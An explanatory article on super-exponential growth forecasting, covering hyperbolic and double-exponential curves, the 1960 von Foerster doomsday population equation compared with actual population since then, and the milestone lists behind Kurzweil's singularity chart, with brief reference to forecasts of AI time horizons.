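# Super-exponential extrapolation: when accelerating growth curves can be trusted

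## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Super-exponential extrapolation is a method of forecasting that fits past data with a curve that grows faster than any exponential, then extends the curve into the future. Researchers have applied it to world population, economic output, prices during hyperinflation, atmospheric carbon dioxide and, in recent years, the capability of AI systems. Some of these curves rise to infinity on a definite date, and the public usually hears about that date rather than the rest of the forecast.

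The best-known example is from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues used 24 estimates of past world population to predict that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, give or take five years, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). A recent example uses the "time horizon" defined by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extrapolated the time horizon for an 80% success rate. One gave a 45% probability, and the other 40%, to growth in which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time", starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal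 showed that any curve built this way reaches infinity in a finite time. With these numbers, it does so after 45 months.

Faster-than-exponential growth includes curves that reach infinity on a specific date and curves that are finite at every date. Over the period covered by the data, both can look much like ordinary exponential growth.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity A grows exponentially when the amount it gains per unit of time is proportional to its size, so dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. The relative growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, stays at k, and the doubling time stays at ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. Human population seems to have grown this way some ten thousand years ago. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) gives it a constant growth time (1/k) of 2,800 years, or one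 doubling about every 1,900 years.

Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, follows the equation dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M), where M is a ceiling. While A is far below M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches M, that term shrinks and growth slows toward zero. The solution is A(t) = M/(1 + (M/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)). Growth per year is largest at the inflection point, where A = M/2. Doubling times lengthen from the start, imperceptibly at first, and once A passes M/2 it can never double again.

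### The feedback exponent

In many processes, feedback is stronger or weaker than proportional. Economists usually allow for this by raising A to a power, dA/dt = kA^r, where the feedback exponent r determines the shape of the curve. At r = 0 the quantity grows in a straight line, gaining a fixed amount per year. At r = ½ it grows as the square of time. As r approaches 1 from below, the power of time becomes enormous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a study of the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI, lists growth as t^1000 for r = 0.999. Any exponential still eventually overtakes such a curve, because the curve's percentage growth rate keeps falling towards zero. At r = 1 the growth is exponential.

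When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. When r = 2, the percentage growth rate is proportional to size, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution is A(t) = 1/(k(t* − t)), which goes to infinity at the singularity date t* = 1/(kA₀). For other values of r above 1, A is proportional to 1/(t* − t)^(1/(r−1)).

A quantity can double infinitely many times in a limited period if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Under dA/dt = kA^r, that fraction is 2^(1−r). At r = 2 it is one half, so if the first doubling takes five years, the next take 2½, 1¼ and so on, and all the doublings together take ten years. Lifland and Jurkovic's "10% less time" corresponds to a fraction of 0.9, and hence to r of about 1.15. Even this seemingly mild adjustment to an exponential makes the curve hyperbolic, and with a first doubling of 4.5 months, its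 doublings add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The time left before the singularity is 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. If something is growing at 10% a year, the singularity is ten years away for r = 2, twenty for r = 1.5 and a hundred for r = 1.1. When r is close to 1, a small error in it therefore changes the date a lot. The formula doesn't include the size of the quantity, which explains an oddity that titotal noticed. An AI whose time horizon started at a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started with a much longer horizon, if both had the same initial doubling time and each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

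A small change to the logistic equation can turn an S-curve into a hyperbola. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* starts from a version of the equation in which growth is proportional to A(M − A), where A is the population and M is its ceiling. The population levels off if M is fixed, but if M rises more than proportionally with A, the gap between them keeps widening and the equation has the population reaching infinity in a finite time.

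### The double exponential and the blow-up condition

A narrow band of curves lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and no choice of r can produce them. The simplest comes from dA/dt = kA log A. Log A then grows exponentially, log A(t) = log A₀ · e^(kt), so A is an exponential of an exponential. The percentage growth rate, k log A, rises without limit, which makes growth super-exponential, but A is finite at every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for that reason.

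Ord gives a test for whether a growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth law is dA/dt = f(A), then A takes time dA/f(A) to grow by a small amount dA. The total time to grow from A₀ to infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(A) over that range, and the curve does so at a finite date only if this integral is finite. This blow-up condition also requires f to stay positive for all A above A₀, because growth stalls if f falls to zero.

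For f(A) = A², the time to grow from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/A², which is 1/A₀. This is finite because each doubling takes half as long as the last. For f(A) = A log A, the time to reach a height A is log log A − log log A₀. This grows very slowly but has no upper limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Its doubling times also shrink towards zero, but the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without bound.

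A small change in the growth law can create a singularity. Squaring the logarithm, so that f(A) = A(log A)², makes the integral finite, at 1/log A₀, and the singularity returns. But when A rises a thousandfold, from a million to a billion, log A rises only by half, from 13.8 to 20.7, so it will be hard to tell from noisy data whether the growth law has one logarithm or two. Curves that aren't hyperbolas can also have singularities. In Ord's table, dA/dt = e^A gives a curve that grows more slowly than any hyperbola as it nears the singularity, but still reaches infinity in finite time. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) uses "hyperexponential" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which Ord calls "singular".

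The condition for a singularity depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, but forecasters can measure f only over a finite range. Ord concludes that, without a strong assumption about the form of f, such measurements can provide limited evidence but can neither confirm a coming singularity nor rule one out. This matters for every fitted date, because if someone fits dA/dt = kA^r and finds r above 1, the formula they chose guarantees a singularity.

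### Four curves from one starting point

Suppose four quantities start at the same level, each initially growing at 10% per time step. The logistic one has a ceiling at ten times its starting level, the hyperbolic one has r = 2, and the double exponential has k = 0.1, with units chosen so that log A = 1 at the start. The table gives their sizes as multiples of the starting level.

| Step | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
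|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |
| 30 | 7.57 | 20.1 | 194 million | no value |

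After three steps, the highest and lowest curves are about 6% apart. At step 5, halfway to the singularity, the hyperbola is 21% above the exponential but only 5% above the double exponential. An analyst with 10% measurement error could not distinguish the hyperbola from the double exponential until about step 6. The exponential and the logistic stay close for longer. They differ by 8% at step 10, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, and the logistic does not reach its inflection point until about step 20.

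The first three doublings take 6.9 steps each for the exponential; 5, 2.5 and 1.25 steps for the hyperbola; 5.3, 3.4 and 2.6 for the double exponential; and 7.3, 8.8 and 16.1 for the logistic. If the data are sound, shrinking doubling times are good evidence of super-exponential growth, but they can't alone distinguish a hyperbola from a double exponential. The double exponential also grows very fast, passing a billion times its starting level just before step 31 and a billion billion times before step 38.

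### How each shape looks on a plot

On linear axes, exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic curves all seem to lie flat for a long time and then take off. The take-off appears to happen where the curve leaves the bottom of the picture, so it moves when the vertical scale changes. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point about hyperbolas, whose growth rate rises steadily, with no unusual acceleration at any moment. A logistic curve shows its S shape only when the data extend well past the inflection point.

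On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so exponential growth is a straight line. The logistic starts out straight and then flattens. Both super-exponential curves bend upwards, and the hyperbola becomes vertical at t*. Most claims of super-exponential growth rest on an upward bend on a log plot, but the bend by itself does not show whether the curve has a singularity.

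A third plot puts the logarithm of size against the logarithm of the time remaining to t*, which makes a hyperbola a straight line with slope −1/(r − 1). In the table, the hyperbolic quantity is 1, 10 and 100 when 10, 1 and 0.1 steps remain, which gives a slope of −1. The other three curves flatten out as t* approaches because they are finite there. Drawing this plot requires choosing t* first, and if an analyst picks the t* that lines the points up best, some of the straightness comes from that choice.

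Two further plots avoid that difficulty. The reciprocal of a hyperbola with r = 2 is a straight line that crosses zero at t*, as *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) explains; in the table, 1/A drops by exactly 0.1 per step. The same work also plots the growth rate against size. If the rate falls in a straight line, growth is logistic, and if it rises in a straight line, the quantity reaches infinity at a fixed time. If the rate instead rises in a straight line with *time*, growth is super-exponential but the quantity never becomes infinite. In Ord's example, a quantity that grows by 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month grows roughly as e^(0.05t²).

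### Where the equation must fail

An exponential has a value at every date, however absurd, but hyperbolic growth reaches a singularity at a finite critical time. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011), which compares the two as descriptions of atmospheric carbon dioxide, notes that the solution with a singularity does not exist beyond that time. The formula for the hyperbola in the table returns −1 at step 20, and titotal got a complex number after entering the year 2030 into the AI time-horizon curve.

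Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model breaks down there and some factor it leaves out takes over. Ord suggests reading growth models the same way, and doubts that anyone who works with them expects an actual infinity. On that reading, the model must break down by t* and may do so much earlier. On a hyperbola, growth time falls linearly to zero at t*. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* argues that human population should leave the curve once the time remaining before t* is comparable to a human life span. With a life span of about 70 years and a singularity in 2026, that would be in the 1950s.

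Growth that proceeds in rounds has a similar limit. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* points out that when time advances in discrete steps, the doubling time cannot shrink below one step. The curve then changes from a hyperbola to a double exponential, but the two are essentially indistinguishable until about one step before the singularity. In a feedback loop, the doubling time cannot shrink below the generation time, which is the time one full round takes.

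The rule that something must break does not apply to measures that can go to infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's success rate reaches 100%. He regards METR's time horizon as somewhat similar. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project expects the time-horizon trend to "eventually shoot to infinity", because it expects AI systems to one day outperform humans at tasks of every length. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but Ord adds that such a system could still lack abilities the test does not cover, such as learning continually or from few examples.

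## Fitting a hyperbola: the 1960 population equation and its outcome

Von Foerster published his doomsday paper in *Science* on 4 November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, his colleagues in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They derived a growth law from an argument about how people cooperate, fitted it to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated a date for doomsday. That date has now passed, so each step can be compared with what happened.

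### From coalitions to a growth law

The authors first imagined a population in paradise, with unlimited food and no predators. Each member has γ offspring per year on average and dies at a rate θ, which is one divided by the average life span. The population N then changes at a rate dN/dt = (γ − θ)N = aN. Here a is the relative growth rate, which the authors called the "productivity" of the individual. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially.

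Members of a crowded population compete for food, and predators find them more easily. Biologists usually allow for this by making the per-capita growth rate, a, fall linearly as the population size, N, rises, which produces the logistic curve. The 1960 paper acknowledged that such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacterial colonies in dishes reasonably well.

They argued that a species that communicates may behave differently, using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Animals that cannot communicate well play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one member's gain is another's loss. People can form coalitions, and if these grow to include everyone, the population amounts to a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger population may then be a more effective player, so that a rises with N instead of falling. As evidence, they cited the steady build-up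 of human societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. The mathematician Sarah Hart puts the argument more plainly in *News just in* (Hart, 2026), writing that people have an advantage over bacteria in a dish because people can think.

To turn this into an equation, the authors "tentatively" assumed that a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k would come from the data. (This k is an exponent, not the rate constant of the previous section.) They described a as a "weak" function of N, so they expected the growth rate to creep up slowly as the population grew. Substituting this into dN/dt = aN gives

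dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k).

This is the feedback equation of the previous section with r = 1 + 1/k. To solve it, collect the N terms on one side, N^(−1−1/k) dN = a₀ dt, and integrate. The result is kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t* − t), where t* comes from the constant of integration. Rearranging gives

N = K/(t* − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

N goes to infinity at t*, which the authors named "doomsday".

The coalition argument supports only the claim that the growth rate rises with population. It gives no reason to prefer a power of N over any other rising function, and the authors gave no separate argument for choosing one. If the growth rate a had risen in proportion to log N, the same argument would have applied, but population would have followed a double exponential with no doomsday.

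### Fitting the 24 estimates

A search of the literature gave the authors 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, or about a hundred generations. They checked whether the estimates were independent and dropped those that seemed to copy one another, so as not to count one guess several times. They then used least squares, which picks the parameter values that make the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. They obtained:

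- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% (root mean square). Because k is close to 1, the formula gives nearly the same result as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026.

A value of k near 1 also means that r is 2.01 and that the growth rate a is almost exactly proportional to the population, rising as N^1.01. Smith and Moore, in a teaching module based on the paper, remind students that the coalition model assumed this exponent would be small, then ask them whether it was. The feedback in the data was much stronger than von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had expected from their argument about coalitions. They could have taken this as a sign that something else was at work, but instead they remarked that the formula was an adequate empirical description of the data even without the reasoning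 that had produced it.

The paper's only graph plots population against time remaining until t*, both on logarithmic scales. The estimates fall close to a straight line, partly because t* had been chosen to minimise the scatter.

The uncertainty of ± 5.50 years puts the singularity between May 2021 and May 2032, too wide a range to identify a particular day. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The 1960 paper gives no reason for choosing that day, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out.

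The paper also contains two arithmetical errors. According to its equation 8, the time the population takes to multiply by p is (1 − p^(−1/k)) times the time remaining. For a doubling, with k = 0.990, the factor is 0.50, but the paper prints 0.445. The printed factor gives a doubling time of 30 years in 1960, and the correct one gives 34. The wrong factor may still be in use. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960 and five years for 2016, where equation 8 gives 34 and 5½. The printed value of a₀, 5.5 × 10⁻¹², is also too high. It is roughly what k = 1 would give, while k = 0.990 gives 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects t* or the population forecast.

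The ± 5.50 years holds only if the formula is right and k and t* are as tightly fixed as their errors suggest. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, finds that t* = 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives "a reasonably nice fit". This shows that a modest change in k can go with a change of more than seventy years in the date. It does not show that the 1960 calculation was wrong, because the fit was judged by eye on a plot that includes data from after 1960. A later fit to population data put the singularity in 2052.

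### How far the fit extrapolated

On how far the curve could be trusted beyond the data, the authors replied that they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond their last observation. That figure is about right as a share of the calendar year, since the 69 years from 1958 to 2026.87 are 3.5% of 1,958.

Measured in population, which determines the growth rate in the fitted law, the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The fitted curve rises from about 95 million people in AD 1 to 2.7 billion in 1958, a factor of 28, or fewer than five doublings. It goes through more than three further doublings between 1958 and 2020, then infinitely many before t*. The data supported the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to population only up to about 3 billion people. The doomsday prediction requires the same relation to hold at 27 billion people, then 270 billion, and so on without limit.

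They also claimed that Charlemagne, with the equation and the population figures he could have known, could have predicted doomsday "accurately within 300 years", Elizabeth I within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. They thought they could predict it within about ten.

The paper shows no working for these figures, but they could come from errors in the population estimate. If K and k are known, the time remaining is roughly K/N, so a 25% error in the population N produces an error of about 25% in the time remaining. That is about 300 of the 1,227 years remaining in 800, and about 110 of the 427 years remaining in 1600. Napoleon's 30 years is about a seventh of the time remaining in 1805. So anyone who had K and k, and who knew the world's population to within a quarter, would have done as well as Charlemagne and Elizabeth. But K and k came from a fit to data that run into the 1950s, so Charlemagne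 could not have known them.

If the authors meant that Charlemagne would have had only the form of the equation, he would have had to estimate all three parameters from eight centuries in which, on the fitted curve, the population grew by less than two thirds. In either case, the authors measured accuracy against 2026.87, the date their own fit had produced. Estimates that approach that date show that the fit is stable, but they are not evidence that anything will happen then.

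For fun, the authors also ran the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human being, N = 1, about 200 billion years ago, though astronomers then estimated that the universe was 24 billion years old. The authors explained that the assumption of communication loses some of its meaning so far back. They set no such limit on the future, though the assumption that people would keep having children at an ever-rising rate was at least as doubtful.

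### The quarrel with the demographers

On the day the paper was published, the New York Times reported that a physicist had "put a definite date on Doomsday". Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces the line from a recent feature in *Science*. Time magazine reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that awaits any population whose growth keeps accelerating, and did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity in 66 years.

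Specialists were more critical. In March 1961, *Science* printed letters headed "Doomsday" from Robertson, Bond and Cronkite, from Howland and from Shinbrot, together with a reply. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, recounts one objection, based on the fact that a pregnancy lasts nine months. The formula's doubling time falls below nine months in May 2025. The curve becomes biologically impossible even earlier. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula passes that rate at the end of 2022. The objection is sound, but it only shows that the curve must fail some time before the singularity, which would not have helped anyone in 1961 judge the forecast for 1980.

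According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale went further, writing that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied that they wanted to show that fertility and mortality alone may be enough to describe the fruit fly, but not human beings. They added that if Coale was still confused, he might ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

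Newkey-Burden quotes a dismissive remark that Harold Dorn made about the forecast in 1962. That April the authors published another letter in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers commonly use "projection" for the consequences of stated assumptions and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper can be read either way, because its subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, but its title gives a specific date.

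The cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby kept the dispute going for decades. His *Papers on World Population* lists the exchange from 1960 to his own 1990 article, *The Scientific Revolution in Demography*, in which he traced the dispute to a disagreement over causes. Demographers worked with fertility and mortality, while the natural scientists also considered people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. He thought this had political consequences, because demographers assumed stability where the natural scientists saw instability. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, describes a broader antagonism between demographers and those who blamed population growth for environmental damage.

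Coale's point about fertility and mortality turned out to matter most. The formula derives the growth rate from the total population alone. A demographer who tracks births and deaths separately can see a fall in the birth rate as soon as it begins, but the fall takes decades to show up in the total.

### World population since 1960

For about thirty years, critics of the formula had to contend with a world population larger than it predicted. The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with reported populations. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) gives the years in which the population reached 3, 4, 5 and 7 billion. The figure for 1980 comes from Al Bayan's *لماذا حدد علماء في 1960 الـ13 من نوفمبر 2026 لنهاية العالم؟*, the one for 1997 from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), and the one for 2024 is the United Nations estimate as reported by Telangana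 Today.

| Year | World population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Population compared with formula | Year in which the formula reaches that population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 7% above | 1964 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 14% above | 1980 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 11% above | 1984 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7% above | 1989 |
| 1997 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6% below | 1994 |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 40% below | 2000 |
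| 2024 | 8.2 | 63 | 87% below | 2004 |

The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when the world already had about 4 billion. That year, the mathematician James Serrin wrote to *Science* under the title "Is Doomsday on Target?" Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, thought that the population was only then passing 4 billion, which was still ahead of the curve. He noted that it would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the current rate of increase, while others believed it had already hit a ceiling. When Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, the lead had shrunk to two or three years.

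The world's population fell behind the formula in about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in the Nigerian Tribune's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13*. A straight line between the table's figures for 1987 and 1997 gives 5.5 billion in 1993, and so does the formula. A 2010 abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society puts the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, so the exact year depends on which estimates one uses. The gap then grew quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the actual population was a little over 6 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when it was under 8 billion. By 2025 the formula's result changes greatly within a year, from 96 billion at the start to 131 billion in the middle, which is the figure in NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026).

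UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* reports that MacEachern considers the formula more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. That is an achievement for a formula with three parameters, and it explains why textbooks kept citing the paper. But the formula was 10% too low in 1980, a larger error than the 7% scatter of the original fit.

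The actual growth rate fell below the fitted curve's rate during the 1970s, roughly twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve. The curve's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite, or 1.5% a year in 1960 and 1.6% in 1963. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to both IBTimes UK and Al Bayan, and then fell. The population grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, against 1.7% on the curve, and by 1.7% a year between 1974 and 1987, against 2.1% on the curve. In 2023, the actual rate was 0.9% and the curve's was 26%.

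The equation required the growth rate to rise in proportion to population, but by 1987 the rate had fallen from its peak even though the population had grown by two thirds since 1960. Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Comparing population totals with the forecast hid the change, because fast growth in the 1960s had pushed the population above the curve, where it stayed until the 1990s. That burst of growth made the forecast look good in 1975, but the curve did not explain it.

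An exponential forecast would have done better. Starting from the formula's 1960 population of 2.8 billion and keeping its 1960 growth rate of 1.5% constant gives 7.5 billion in November 2026, about 10% below the actual figure. The success is partly luck, since real growth was faster than 1.5% at first and slower later. But it shows how much of the 1960 forecast's error came from assuming that the growth rate would keep rising, which is what makes the curve hyperbolic.

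### The fall in fertility and the passing of the date

Growth slowed because women had fewer children. The average fell from about four per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The usual explanations, listed by IBTimes UK, are easier access to contraception, more schooling and paid work for women, the move to cities and changing ideas about family size.

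In its latest projections, from 2024, the United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the organisation puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* summarises work by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that world fertility probably fell below the replacement level in 2026 and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056 if the trend continues.

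The demographer Wolfgang Lutz told Discover in 1997 that the world's population would probably never double again, and current projections are consistent with this. The population took 44 years to double from 2 to 4 billion, from 1930 to 1974, and nearly half a century to double again to 8 billion. By the test in the previous section, lengthening doubling times rule out hyperbolic growth for this period. A logistic curve would also show them, but the UN projects that the population will fall after its peak rather than level off at a ceiling.

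On Friday 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The anniversary had put the paper back in the news for weeks, and on 12 November the BBC asked Hart to discuss it on the radio. Some coverage, including that of UA.News, described the model as exponential, which gets the paper's central idea wrong. MacEachern, who notes that von Foerster had once worked as a stage magician, treated the date as showmanship in support of a serious argument. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, said scientists should look at the history of failed predictions before making claims about future threats.

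The forecast fails even at the upper end of its stated error, May 2032. That date is still five years away, but with t* = 2032.37 the curve would put today's population above 30 billion, far more than the actual number.

### Whether the forecast helped to avert itself

The authors wanted their forecast to fail. They argued that since people now shape their own environment, people could also control their numbers, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population at whatever level society chose. This would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or reducing the average family to a little over two children. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one of the means under discussion.

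The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and women have a little over two children on average. This is almost exactly what the 1960 paper called for, which raises the question of whether the paper helped bring it about.

There is some evidence that people listened. Newspapers covered the paper widely, Walt Kelly drew three *Pogo* cartoons about it, and Newkey-Burden mentions that it came up in policy debates in 1963 and 1971. But nobody has linked those debates to the number of children people had, and the timing makes a large effect unlikely. The world growth rate peaked only three years after publication, and most of the decline in fertility came after the mid-1970s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find a downward trend in 219 of the 236 countries they studied, and contraception, schooling and urban life can explain such a widespread decline far more easily than an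 article in *Science* can.

According to Gibbs, population was also already a major scientific and political concern by 1960, when the paper appeared, and it became a mainstream one after Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* in 1968. If public alarm did help to lower birth rates, von Foerster and his colleagues probably contributed only a little to that alarm.

Even a large effect would not justify the extrapolation. The growth law assumes that a bigger and better connected population always grows faster, while the peoplo-stat assumes that the same population can decide to grow more slowly. Sciencing suggests that human cooperation may itself have made the equation fail. Contraception and schooling came from the kind of cooperation the authors had in mind, and they lowered the growth rate. A larger coalition can therefore raise or lower the growth rate, but the authors chose the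 direction when they wrote down a = a₀N^(1/k), before they looked at any data.

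## Checking the data: milestone lists and reconstructed history

Von Foerster and his colleagues screened their population estimates for copies before they fitted a curve. Claims about acceleration over thousands or billions of years need at least as much care. Some of these claims rest on lists of milestones, such as the origin of life, the first tools and the invention of writing. Others rest on estimates of population and economic output for centuries when hardly any government measured either.

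### Where the milestones came from

Early in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil presents a chart of milestones as evidence for his law of accelerating returns, the claim that the rate of technological change itself rises exponentially. The chart plots the time from each event to the next against the time since the event, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gaps between events shrink from billions of years for the earliest to decades for those of the last century.

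Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster. He first listed 20 milestones with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice of events could be biased. In response, he gathered thirteen timelines for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a *Scientific American* article on the early universe, lists from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself.

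Together they held 302 dates. Modis sorted these into time buckets that widen logarithmically going back, each chosen to catch one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet.

By Modis's account, only two of the thirteen timelines, Boyer's and his own, answered the question of which 25 milestones mattered most. Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so that each second represents about 475 years. His last eleven entries are roughly 500 years apart, apparently because he described what happened in each second. Modis noticed this, and also that Sagan's was the only other list to cover the twentieth century. He filled the gap in recent milestones from his own list, so the milestones that matter most to any forecast came largely from one person.

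The lists also disagree about dates. They put the control of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. One dates writing to 40,000 years ago, while others date it to 5,000 or 6,000 years ago. Modis admitted in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that he had supplied the dates for Boyer's list, that the other lists had heavily influenced his own list, and that one source was a page a biology professor had posted for a class.

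The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil's chart treats the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as innovations, when a similar series of divisions could be plotted for the cow. Each group in a species' classification, from class down to species, is younger than the one that contains it, so tracing any single species' ancestry this way produces events that crowd towards the present. Modis's data have the same problem. Three of his thirteen lists, with 60 dates between them, cover only human evolution and its primate background, and one of those entries is a single fossil jaw. Nine consecutive canonical milestones, from the first primates to the burial of the dead, are stages on the way to modern humans.

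### How a list creates its own singularity

Even a list free of these faults can produce Kurzweil's line. If equally important events happen at a steady rate, but the chance of remembering one is inversely proportional to its age, a list made from memory will include about as many events from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago. The events will be spread evenly in logarithmic time, although their rate never increased.

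The table shows the simplest such list, with one event at each power of ten. It gives the dates for a compiler working in the year 2000 and for one working in the year 1000.

| Age of the event when the list is made (years) | Time to the next event (years) | Date on the list made in 2000 | Date on the list made in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | about 10 million BC | about 10 million BC |
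| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | about 1 million BC | about 1 million BC |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | about 98,000 BC | about 99,000 BC |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | about 8000 BC | about 9000 BC |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1000 | about AD 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 1900 | 900 |
| 10 | 9 | 1990 | 990 |

The gap after each event is nine tenths of the event's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If T is the year of the list and t the date of an event, milestones arrive at a rate of 1/(0.9(T − t)), which is a hyperbola with its singularity at T. After the event ten years before the list, the next gaps are 9 years, 0.9 years, 0.09 years and so on, which add up to ten years. Extrapolating the pattern therefore predicts infinitely many milestones by the year the list was compiled, whether that year is 1000 or 2000.

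A milestone list compiled in the year 1000 and one compiled centuries later may describe the same history, but the later compiler has forgotten the events of 900 and 990 that seemed important in 1000. If growth were truly hyperbolic, both lists would give the same singularity date. A fair test would therefore compare lists made centuries apart, because a single list can't show whether the date shifts.

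Modis's own dates show how little the chart helps in predicting when a singularity might be due. Measured from 2000, the gap between a milestone and the next one is 50% of the milestone's age for the wheel and writing, 41% for Greek democracy, 63% for the invention of zero and 59% for the Renaissance. Measured from 1800, the figures are 52%, 45%, 73% and 93%. On axes that cover ten powers of ten, the two sets of points would look much alike. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and finding the singularity due at once. Kelly loosely calls the pattern exponential growth, but his point holds for the milestone chart.

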